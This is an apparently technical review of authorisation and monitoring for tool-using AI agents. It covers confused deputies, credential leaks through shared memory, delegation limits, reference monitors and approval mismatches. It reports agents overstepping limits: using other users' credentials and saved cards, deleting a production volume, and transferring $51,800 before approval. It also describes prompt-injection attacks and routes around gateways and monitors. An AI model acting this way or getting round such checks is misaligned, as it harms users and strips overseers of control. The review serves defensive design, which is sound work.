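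Under the more common arrangement, called ambient authority, a program's permissions apply to whatever object it names, no matter who supplied the name. The Unix printing program in the file race has this problem. The solution Borisov and colleagues recommend resembles Hardy's, because a file descriptor both identifies a file and permits its use.

Most agents also name their targets by customer number, email address or volume ID. An agent's prompt may combine its operator's rules, its user's request and text from a stranger's email, and the agent may act on all of them with the same credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that applies capabilities all the way from the user to the tool.

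### When the agent has access and the user does not

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition. Let R be the set of permissions, so that (a, b) ∈ R means a may access b. An agent that accesses a target for a logged-in user is a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks a company's agent to show all employee salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the HR database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, it gives the employee access that the company has withheld.

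An agent may correctly report that it is reading the salaries in the HR database. If the request matches only one database and the data are current, the checks in the earlier sections would not stop the action. But whether the action is allowed also depends on who asked for it.

A harness needs to check the employee's own permissions separately from their identity. Siu and colleagues classify this case as a failure of "source authorization", but the case meets their definition of that property, which only requires the instruction to come from an authenticated source.

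Taken literally, the formal condition also covers too much. A shop's customers can't write to its refund ledger, but its support agent can, so every legitimate refund would count as a case of the confused deputy problem. The harness needs to determine whether the user is entitled to have this action done for them, even if they couldn't do it themselves.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a partial solution. A gateway identifies the user from their session, checks whether that user may act through the agent's service account, and only then attaches the account's credential. This would stop the salary request. But an HR manager who passes the check could access everything the service account can, because the database checks the account's permissions, not the manager's.

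The user's identity must also come from a source other than the model. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents that serve several people in one conversation. The tools accepted whichever requester the agent named. In 22% to 72% of episodes with tools, an agent made at least one call that conflicted with what the speaker wanted or was allowed to do. Many of these episodes still passed a check of the final outcome.

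### Another user's login in the agent's memory

Agents can use the wrong person's authority even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies agents that keep notes from earlier sessions in a memory shared by all users. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and stored 763 past logins from 99 people.

For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included another user's credential. Agents rarely used one. DeepSeek Flash used one in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note and 3 of 60 with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 used one in 0 of 30.

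In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the user's credential for one app with somebody else's and presented it as a record from the user's previous sessions. The only warning sign was that the username did not match the user's name. Each of the seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, used the credential in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of them. In another run, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the task's tests.

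Stating the owner's name in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Much of the misuse returned when the note named the wrong owner, so the harness should take the name from the authenticated session. A separate memory for each user would keep the credentials apart altogether, and So et al. recommend owner names only as a second layer behind access control.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

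*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools a model can call ("capability" here means a tool, not a reference in Hardy's sense). Per-call authorisation determines whether a call with specific values is allowed for this user in this session.

Suppose an operator gives a support agent a refund tool. The model proposes a refund with an amount, a destination account and a payment ID. The harness confirms that the amount is a number and that the other values have the right format. A refund of ten times the purchase price to a stranger's account would also pass, because these checks show only that the tool can process the call, not that anyone has permitted it.

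Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three sets of software for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The audit looked for a check, active by default, that compares a call's values with a policy and blocks the call unless the policy allows it. All three let developers restrict which tools are available, but none had such a check:

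- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool the model named, usually check the format of its arguments, and run it.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then runs it with the model's arguments.
- Stripe's toolkit can restrict the types of action and the permissions of the key, but within those limits it forwards the model's amounts and customer IDs unchanged.

To test this, Mellafe Zuvic sent a fixed, unauthorised change of payout account through LangChain to a mock payment service, and LangChain carried it out. A companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote service, which may have its own checks.

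In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found no built-in authorisation in the three frameworks and partial protection in MCP's rules, such as tokens that work on only one server. Their company, VotalAI, sells controls of this kind, but their result for LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's. Both audits examined default settings, and developers can add their own checks, so neither shows how many finished products lack such checks.

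Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, blocks unlisted tools, values outside the operator's lists, and amounts over a ceiling. It can also require a key that prevents duplicate payments. It blocked 48 prepared bad calls and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that tried to get around it. An earlier version accepted "not a number", a special value in computing, as an amount, because testing whether that value is over the ceiling always returns false. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but with so few calls, the false-block rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

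Fixed lists suit a company's payout account, which rarely changes, but whether a refund is allowed depends on details of the order, such as who placed it, which card they used and how much they paid. A harness can get these facts from the system of record, as Sankar and colleagues' guard does for ownership. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) adds that the authorisation must cover the resource the call reaches after any aliases and redirections are resolved. Otherwise the harness might check one object while the tool acts on another.

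Even a sound check of each call can miss a limit on the total. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe several service agents that each give a customer a credit within their own limits, but together exceed the company's cap on compensation. Preventing this requires checking all the agents' calls against a running total.

### How a summary of invoices becomes a payment

An agent often passes part of its task to another agent, and the limits on the task can get lost in the hand-off. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a read-only task ends in a payment:

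1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains a request for a payment.
3. It passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit.
4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service verifies the credential and makes the payment.

The payment service has no record of how the task began. The credential identifies the calling program, but not the user's request or its limits. Even if the invoice is genuine and the amount and payee are correct, the payment is unauthorised because the user asked only for a summary.

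This is an illustration, not a reported incident, but common set-ups leave the gap open. Surapani and colleagues assessed a standard MCP set-up, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a hypothetical workflow between two companies. None of them narrows authority when one agent passes a task to another. In Bedrock, an agent calls another with the permissions of its own role rather than a reduced set based on what the user delegated.

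The harness can stop such a chain early if it attaches the limits to the task. In a second example, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The harness refuses the agent's call to the HR system because the task covers only the calendar. It doesn't need to recognise the invitation as an attack, so it would also stop an agent that looked up salaries by mistake.

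### Permissions that narrow at each hand-off

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor that gives each agent a capability with a list of limits. These specify who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the allowed operations and destinations, and how many further hand-offs may follow. When one agent delegates to another, the new capability must satisfy all of these conditions:

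- Its purpose lies within the old purpose.
- Its data, operations and destinations are each a subset of the old ones.
- It allows fewer further hand-offs.

In their example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and passes the formatting to another agent.

| | Summarising agent | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential clauses | Confidential clauses |
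| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | Reply to the user, internal systems | Reply to the user |

If the summarising agent tries to add an outside web address to the formatting agent's destinations, the monitor blocks the hand-off before the formatting agent starts. In the invoice example, the first agent would have no permission to make payments, so it could not pass that permission on.

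Revoking a capability also revokes every capability derived from it. Before each action, the monitor checks the whole chain back to the user's original grant. If a user cancels a task while part of it is waiting in a queue, an agent that picks up that part later can't act on it.

The researchers tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as handling email and reviewing code. It blocked all 45 prepared violations and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. This shows only that the program enforces its own rules, because every violation broke one of them. In a more realistic test, agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, held conversations, read hostile text and could try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and agents still completed all 45 legitimate tasks.

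In a separate test of whole workflows, DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations both cut the leak rate from 73% to 20%. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, stopping all of them while the list stopped none. In five of these, an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

All nine remaining leaks in the conversation test occurred in code review, where the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks, because a monitor that ignores what a message contains must make the same decision about a harmless comment and one containing a secret. A filter that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak, but it let agents complete only 20% of legitimate tasks.

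The monitor also depends on the first grant being right. A separate program, which the researchers assume is trustworthy, turns the user's task into that grant. When they added one outside destination to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Three other mistakes, including leaving out a necessary operation, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. The researchers also note that the monitor can't control actions that bypass it, and that data must keep its labels when an agent rewrites it.

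These grants cover kinds of data, such as customer records, rather than individual records. An agent that added a note to the wrong customer's record would probably pass, so a harness would still need to check the target.

### The work of writing narrow permissions

One objection is that narrow permissions take a lot of work to write, and that any gap in them will block useful actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides evidence that they take a lot of work. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

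The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which postponed most of the decisions. About 60% of the excessive actions in this group went through. People approved 133 of these, and 15 ran automatically. The group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually, and the rules did not reliably save time overall.

Software could write the permissions instead. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small model to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions the task needs. Limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access an agent would have with every permission. Adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

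But the predictions also left 21% of the test tasks without a permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, did so in 11% of tasks, and both figures are above Noyan's target of less than 10%. The test had only 100 tasks, all from an invented company. The permissions were broad, such as reading a database, so they would not specify whose records an agent may read.

A missing permission does not have to end the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that also derives permissions from the user's request, but when it refuses a call, it opens a dialog where the user can decide whether to allow it. This interrupts the user, and Yan's results suggest that people will approve many actions they never asked for.

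The best reply to the objection is that a company doesn't need a separate permission for every record. One rule can limit refunds to the requester's own orders, the original card and the amount paid, with the details looked up in the system of record each time. Somebody still has to write that rule and handle exceptions, such as a cancelled card, but the work grows with the number of tools, not orders. Hardy also reports that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems based on access lists, because they replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy's company built such a system, so this assessment isn't neutral.

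Leaving the agent to choose the least powerful tool is unreliable. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

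## Placing the check outside the model

A permission rule or a version check protects a record only if the agent can't bypass it. PocketOS's rules were only text in the prompt, so they gave no such protection. Security researchers worked on where to put such checks long before AI agents existed, when the untrusted party was a person sharing a computer with others.

### Anderson's three requirements

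In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. Any of them might write a program to read files they weren't cleared for. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

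- It must be tamper-proof, or someone could change its decisions.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to be tamper-proof and verifiable too.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how an existing system failed all three. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, the operating system suspended that limit to do the work, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself didn't qualify as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

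Saltzer and Schroeder later named the second requirement "complete mediation", as Son (2026) notes in *Governed MCP*. It covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it calls for caution about reusing old results. A harness that looked up a server's environment on Monday shouldn't rely on that result on Friday if someone could have changed the environment since.

Many current guardrails are libraries that run in the same process as the agent's code. Son points out that an agent that can run code in that process can skip the library, replace its functions or change its verdict. This matters less when the model only returns text to a separate harness, but a coding agent with a shell may still be able to edit the harness's files.

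### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a harness had been checking the PocketOS agent's calls and its task was confined to staging. The deletion would have gone like this:

1. **Intercept.** The harness receives the call and does not run it yet.
2. **Resolve the target.** Using its own credential, the harness asks the hosting company which environments the volume belongs to.
3. **Compare with policy.** It compares the answer with the limit it stored when the task began, which is "staging only".
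4. **Execute or refuse.** If they match, it sends the deletion with the same ID that it looked up. If they differ, or the lookup fails, it refuses.
5. **Tell the model.** It returns the result, or an error that names the rule and makes clear that nothing was deleted.

A developer could easily leave out the second step. Suppose the deletion tool has an argument for the environment, so that the model writes environment="staging" next to the volume's ID. The harness might then check that argument:

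```
on delete_volume(volume_id, environment):
    if environment == "staging":
        send_delete(volume_id)
    else:
        refuse("Nothing was deleted. This task covers only staging.")
```

This check is outside the model, runs on every call to the tool and is short enough to verify. It would probably still have allowed the PocketOS deletion. The agent seems to have mistaken the volume for a staging one, so it would have written "staging", and the harness would have applied a sound rule to a label it had not verified. The deletion uses only the ID, which the check never examines.

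The second version takes the environment from the hosting company's data:

```
on delete_volume(volume_id):
    environments = look_up_environments(volume_id)
    if environments == {"staging"}:
        send_delete(volume_id)
    else:
        refuse("Nothing was deleted. This volume is not only in staging.")
```

The model's description of the volume no longer affects the decision. The model can still supply the wrong ID, but the lookup will then return the facts about the volume with that ID. The code compares the whole set of environments because one Railway volume can exist in several. If the lookup finds nothing, the set is empty and the harness blocks the action.

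This version would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong staging volume. It also leaves a short gap between the lookup and the deletion. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, ranks a check just before dispatch below a conditional write but above observing the effect afterwards.

### Keeping the agent's claims out of the facts

A monitor needs a rule for where all its facts come from. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the developer fixes a tool's destination when registering it, and the active task supplies the purpose, so a destination or label that the model writes can't change the monitor's decision.

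Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a gate that accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. They tested it on simulated customer service with a 26-billion-parameter model. On airline tasks, the unguarded agent broke the written policy in 234 of the 353 calls that changed something. With the gate, it did so in 3 of 116 such calls. In retail, violations fell from 188 of 611 calls to 40 of 582.

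The airline violation rate without the gate depends on how strictly the rule on when the customer must confirm is read. It was 66.3% on a strict reading and 36.8% on a looser one. The agent also made two-thirds fewer changes with the gate, but task success held steady or improved.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Allow the change only if the customer has confirmed it" blocks the call when there is no record of a confirmation. "Block the change if the ticket is basic economy" lets the call through if nobody has looked up the ticket type. The first form is safer for irreversible actions.

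A monitor also enforces a faulty rule exactly as written. When a language model turned the retail policy into rules, one draft required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any of them. Yu and colleagues compared each draft rule with the tools' descriptions and found faults of this general kind in 29 of 79 airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules.

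Some claims never appear in a call's arguments. *StateMirror* (2026) works out what a coding agent's command assumes and tests it on the live system. For example, if the agent proposes to run a script from a certain folder, *StateMirror* first checks that the script is there. If the script were missing, the command would just fail, so this check mostly saves a wasted step. The same method could prevent damage in the FLUSHDB case, where the command assumed that the connection was on the staging database. A harness could query the server to find out which database the connection was using.

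### When the facts are only probable

A hosting company knows for certain which environment a volume is in. But nobody keeps a register of which files contain sensitive data, so a monitor may have to rely on a detector that returns a probability. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), requires yes-or-no facts, so each one needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, a message that is 45% likely to be confidential and another that is 25% likely both count as harmless, even though the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

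Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities and calculate the risk of the whole sequence of actions. Their monitor holds a state, s, which records things like which files may be sensitive. It handles each proposed call, t, in a cycle:

1. **Intercept.** The monitor pauses the call.
2. **Evaluate.** It works out the state the call would lead to, s′ = Δ(s, t), where Δ describes what each tool does. It then tests s′ against the policy.
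3. **Commit.** If the policy allows s′, the call runs and s′ becomes the current state. If not, the monitor blocks the call, keeps s and sends the agent an explanation.

In one example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, combines the output with file B and sends the result to a vendor. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B has a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The vendor receives sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and redaction fails.

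If these events are independent, the second route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total risk is then 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272, or 27.2%.

But these events may not be independent. In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive, so the probability of both happening is 0.1. This also never coincides with B being sensitive, so the two risks add up to 0.3. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would allow the transfer under the calculation that assumes independence and block it under the worst case.

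Finding the exact worst case takes too long for large tasks, because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. The researchers use a faster approximation and prove that it is never below the exact worst case, so if the approximation is under the company's limit, the worst case is too.

The guarantee holds only if the probabilities supplied to the monitor are right. If file B is really 60% likely to be sensitive, the transfer has at least a 60% chance of leaking something, but the monitor still reports 30%. The proof also assumes that an attacker can't make the detector or the redaction tool fail more often, and that someone has correctly described what each tool does. Solko-Breslin and colleagues concede that the last assumption fails for agents that write their own scripts, because nobody can model the scripts in advance.

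In tests on two benchmarks of agent tasks, the monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk was over the limit, and at most 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary. A method that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the risky actions on one benchmark. However, the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and computed the correct answers from those same numbers, so the tests support the mathematics but don't show how well the monitor works with real detectors. On long tasks that combine many files, the worst-case risk can also approach 100%, and the monitor would then block nearly everything.

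### Holding an action until there is more evidence

Some actions can be judged harmless or dangerous only by what follows. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a code repository. A web guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so a monitor that refused them would disrupt a lot of legitimate work, but allowing them would sometimes let in a malicious script.

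KAIROS can release an action, refuse it or hold it. In this case it writes the hook to a copy of the folder that only the agent can see, and the agent keeps working. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The monitor refuses that request and discards the hook, and the user's real folder never changes.

A monitor limited to an immediate yes or no has to decide about the hook before any of this happens. KAIROS only has to decide before the effect becomes irreversible. How it does so depends on the kind of effect:

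| Effect | How KAIROS handles it |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Applies it to a copy, then merges or discards the copy |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a page or other data | Decides before sending, because the agent needs the reply |
| Answering the user | Does not hold it |

Fetching has to be on the list because a request can leak secrets in its address. An email or a payment can wait if the agent needs only an acknowledgement, but the monitor has to decide before it is sent, because afterwards there is no copy to discard.

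The policy lets an action run immediately if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and its destination is allowed to receive the data. It blocks any action that a rule forbids and holds the rest for another decision-maker to decide on. In the tests, this decision-maker was a second language model.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 82.7% without a defence. With a strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't verify, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and any difference in the number of attacks stopped was within the normal variation between runs.

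The strict version shows how much useful work a cautious yes-or-no monitor can lose. But it removed both holding and the second model, so the comparison doesn't show how much holding alone contributed. The benchmark also presents every action as a named tool call with labelled arguments. In real use, KAIROS would receive only file operations and network requests, which are harder to interpret.

Holding an action can disrupt the agent's later steps. Agents with KAIROS completed 37.1% of tasks on a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5% for undefended agents. Tasks that continued past one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%. If KAIROS refuses a request after the agent has received a stand-in reply, the false reply stays in the model's context, so the monitor has to notify the agent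 that the request never went out.

KAIROS would probably have held the PocketOS deletion, since by default it holds requests to any service that the policy doesn't name. But whoever decided on the held request would still have had to look up the ID to find out that the volume was in production.

### Counting the ways around a monitor

The PocketOS agent deleted the volume by sending a web request, so a check attached to a tool called delete_volume might never have run. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of permission gates. An agent can often produce the same effect through several tools with different checks, so a gate's developers should state which routes it covers.

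One option is to put the monitor at a point that tool calls, shell commands and scripts all pass through. KAIROS does this by running the agent in a virtual machine and checking what crosses the machine's boundary, where all three appear as the same file and network operations. However, the monitor receives only an address and some data, without the tool's name or the role of each argument. To stop the PocketOS deletion by looking up the volume, someone would have to program the monitor to recognise Railway's delete request and find the volume ID in it. Hempel and colleagues recommend monitoring both the boundary and the tool calls, because checks on tools can express more detailed rules.

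Claims of complete coverage are hard to verify, even for the person making them. Son's Governed MCP is a gateway for tool calls, built into the core of an experimental operating system. The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through the gateway. In July 2026 Son withdrew this claim, after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated:

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Not mediated |
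|---|---|---|---|
| Functions open to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 13 |

Ten of the 16 unmediated paths are harmless, according to Son, because they only read system information or use no protected resource. The other six reach protected resources and include functions for fetching data and sending messages. If the ten harmless paths are excluded, the gateway covers 43 of 49, or 88%. That percentage is a poor measure of safety, since an agent needs only one open path to bypass the gateway. Son plans to close all six.

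The requirement that people can verify the monitor is also hard to meet with Governed MCP. The gateway runs inside a kernel of about 194,000 lines of code, and a flaw in that kernel could compromise it. The gateway's most important check is itself a language model. In a test with 101 tool calls, the gateway missed 7 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it missed 27 of the 37 dangerous calls.

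A call that passes through the gateway may still reach a different target from the one the gateway checked. Son excludes changes that happen after the check, so the gateway is not designed to stop anything like the Unix file race.

### What a monitor cannot look up

No system of record stores the user's intention, so somebody has to turn the request into rules, and the monitor can't detect when they have left one out.

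Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show how hard this is with the seemingly simple task of sending the public part of a private report to Alice exactly once. Their monitor looks up Alice's address in the company directory and compares it with the address in the agent's call. It also retrieves the text from a store of earlier results, so the agent can't claim to send the summary while sending the full report.

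The first set of rules let the agent send Alice any public text, even if it had nothing to do with the report. The researchers added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields, but the agent could still run that tool on the wrong document and send her the result. Another rule, requiring the tool's input to be the right report, prevented this. The monitor worked correctly throughout, and only someone who knew what the user wanted could see which rules were missing.

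The records can also be wrong. If someone has tampered with the directory, the monitor will approve the false address and reject the real one. A harness can compare two independent records before the most harmful actions, but many facts have only one source.

Other facts are not in any record the monitor can trust. In one of the banking tasks that Yu and colleagues used, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. Their gate allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. It refused the attacker's account but also the real one, because neither was in the bank's history.

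The same problem was worse in the Slack tasks, where agents often have to read messages to find out whom to contact. After a rule was corrected so that it properly required the user to have named the target, none of the 105 attacks ran, down from 15. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

A company can reduce this problem by recording more. If developers had to label temporary tables when they created them, a harness could let an agent drop those tables and still protect the rest. The developer or program that created the table would have to add the label, because a label the agent could add just before the deletion would be another unverified claim.

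## Matching an approval to the action that runs

No database holds what a user wants, so before some actions the harness has to ask a person. A "yes" helps only if it applies to the action that then runs. It may not, even when the approval is real and nobody is attacking the system:

- **The answer reaches another request.** Two requests are open, and the harness applies the user's answer to the wrong one.
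- **The amount or target changes.** A manager approves one sum and the agent sends another.
- **The circumstances change.** A manager approves a payment, and the company then blocks the supplier.
- **One approval serves twice.** The reply to a payment request gets lost, and the agent pays again.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten programs that run agents. They could test eight of them for a mismatch between the action a person approved and the action that ran, and found that it could happen in four.

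### A transfer that ran before its approval

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tests agents on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half the tasks, the agent works with a simulated manager who grants or denies requests through a queue. Before taking certain actions, the agent must confirm that the manager has approved them.

One task is to release money from a reserve to reimburse a customer for roof work. In one attempt, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had approval for $43,650 and then found evidence that supported $51,800.

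| Simulated time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:25:15 | The manager approves $43,650 |
| 09:35:57 | The agent requests approval for $51,800 |
| 09:37:34 | The agent reads the new request, which is still pending |
| 09:38:59 | The agent transfers $51,800 |
| 09:42:10 | The manager approves $51,800 |

The agent had read the correct status 85 seconds before it acted, so fresher information would not have helped. The manager agreed to the amount about three minutes later, but when the agent made the transfer, $8,150 of it had no approval and the manager could still have refused. In another attempt at the same task, Gemini waited for the approval and passed.

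At 09:43, the records contained a $51,800 transfer and an approval for $51,800. The fault is visible only in the order of events, because the transfer ran at 09:38:59 and the approval came at 09:42:10. The simulated bank's transfer tool did not enforce the queue either. A harness that required an unused approval for the exact amount would have refused the transfer until the approval came.

### How common the mismatches were

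Rupawalla audited nine tasks for this kind of failure. The audit covered fee waivers, as well as loan payments, transfers and draws above $25,000. It matched each action to an earlier approval for the same amount and target, and counted each approval only once.

| Model | Attempts that included such an action | Attempts with a mismatch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 17 | 27% |
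| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 13 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 41 mismatched actions, 31 had no earlier approval, five were above the approved amount and five were below it. In six cases a matching approval arrived afterwards.

The rates depend heavily on the tasks. Twelve of Sol's 13 mismatches came from two tasks, so a different selection could easily reorder the models. Grok had no mismatches, but it fully completed 36.5% of its attempts at tasks with the manager, the same as Gemini and less than the other two models. Grok 4.7 also played the manager in every run, and nobody has tested whether that helped it.

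Sol made all five payments below the approved amount. It had approval to pay off a loan with $33,973.81 and paid $33,953.34, which was the correct payoff. A harness that required an exact match would have stopped this correct payment because of a $20.47 difference. Rupawalla counts all five payments as violations because the approval was for an exact sum. If a company doesn't mind agents paying less than the approved amount, its managers can approve payments "up to" a limit. That should be the manager's choice, because paying too little can also do harm, for example by leaving a loan open.

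### One slot or an ID for each request

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions that the builder of a harness has to make, with a rule and a test for each. One is how the harness matches an answer to a request.

The simplest design has a single slot for the "current request". Suppose a user is about to approve the deletion of a temporary file when a payment request replaces the deletion request in the slot. The user's click then approves the payment. If each request has its own ID, the answer carries the ID of the request that was on the screen, and the harness refuses any answer whose ID is unknown or belongs to a request that has already been answered.

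Joshi labels each rule by the strength of its evidence. The rules for approval requests vary a good deal:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show the harness's own warning before the agent's description | Tested |
| Never answer a request automatically while the harness is running | Tested |
| When the user presses Stop, withdraw open requests, refuse late answers and tell the model that nobody refused | Tested |
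| Match answers to requests by ID | A written design, believed to be common in other harnesses |
| Keep requests open across a restart | Undecided |

"Tested" means that a test passed in Crewroom, a private desktop harness that Joshi built, mostly with scripted replies in place of a real model. A separate self-assessment of Crewroom did not cover the approval rules because it ran in a mode with nobody to ask for approval. The restart problem occurred when Crewroom closed with a request open. The program returned "cancel" as it shut down, and the model treated this as a refusal by the user.

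The ID rule hardly needs an experiment, since its benefit follows from how it works. But an ID alone doesn't stop the content of a request from changing. If the agent can edit request 7 after the user has read it, a "yes" to request 7 may approve something the user hasn't read. The harness therefore has to keep its own copy of the call and run that copy.

Some of Joshi's other rules also concern identity. A harness should match each tool's result to its call by ID, because calls that run in parallel can finish in a different order. A permanent permission to run a command outside the sandbox (the restricted area where agents' commands normally run) should cover only a command that matches the approved one byte for byte. Joshi tested both of these rules. A sandbox rule that blocks a file by its path has the same weakness as the old Unix check, since someone can rename the file and read it under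 the new name. Joshi recommends blocking renaming and moving as well, but the evidence for the complete rule is rated only "believed". The catalogue has no rule for identifying a web page.

### When the approved command does more than it shows

A command identical to the approved one can still have an effect the approver didn't intend. In *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a developer approves the command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a version of the code. The project has a hook that first adds every changed file to that version. The agent later runs exactly the approved command, and the saved version includes a file of scratch notes that the developer never meant to save.

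This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%) with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Wang planted the hook, so the rate does not show how often this happens in ordinary projects. But no attacker was involved, and this kind of hook is common.

Wang also built a signed token that ties an approval to a person, an agent, a session, a tool, its arguments, a scope and an expiry time. The token stopped agents from using an approval given to another agent or in another session. It made almost no difference in the git case, because every field on the token still matched. To catch that kind of mismatch, a harness has to compare the result of the command with what the person approved.

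### Binding an approval to a result

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch that makes this comparison. In their main example, a company approves marking invoice 4711 as paid:

1. **State the result.** The company's application, not the agent, writes down which changes it will accept. Here the invoice's status goes from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else changes. The user or a company policy confirms this.
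2. **Bind the approval.** EffectMatch ties the confirmation to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan, the policy in force, the connector that will make the change, an expiry time and one particular execution. If the target, the value or any of these details changes, the approval is void. If the company blocks the supplier in the meantime, for example, the payment needs a new approval.
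3. **Use it up.** Before the command can have any effect, EffectMatch marks the approval as used, in a single step. A retry or a second worker then finds it spent. It stays spent even if the program crashes a moment later.
4. **Check the exits.** EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it finds a route it can't classify, it doesn't start.
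5. **Run the command provisionally.** The command runs inside a database transaction that EffectMatch can still undo. EffectMatch records every change, including those made by triggers, which are rules that the database runs automatically.
6. **Compare.** If the changes match the approved result, EffectMatch issues a one-use permit for that provisional change, checks the conditions again and makes the change permanent. Otherwise it undoes everything.
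7. **Save the decision.** Later tasks read it before they start, so none of them continues as if a rejected payment had gone through.

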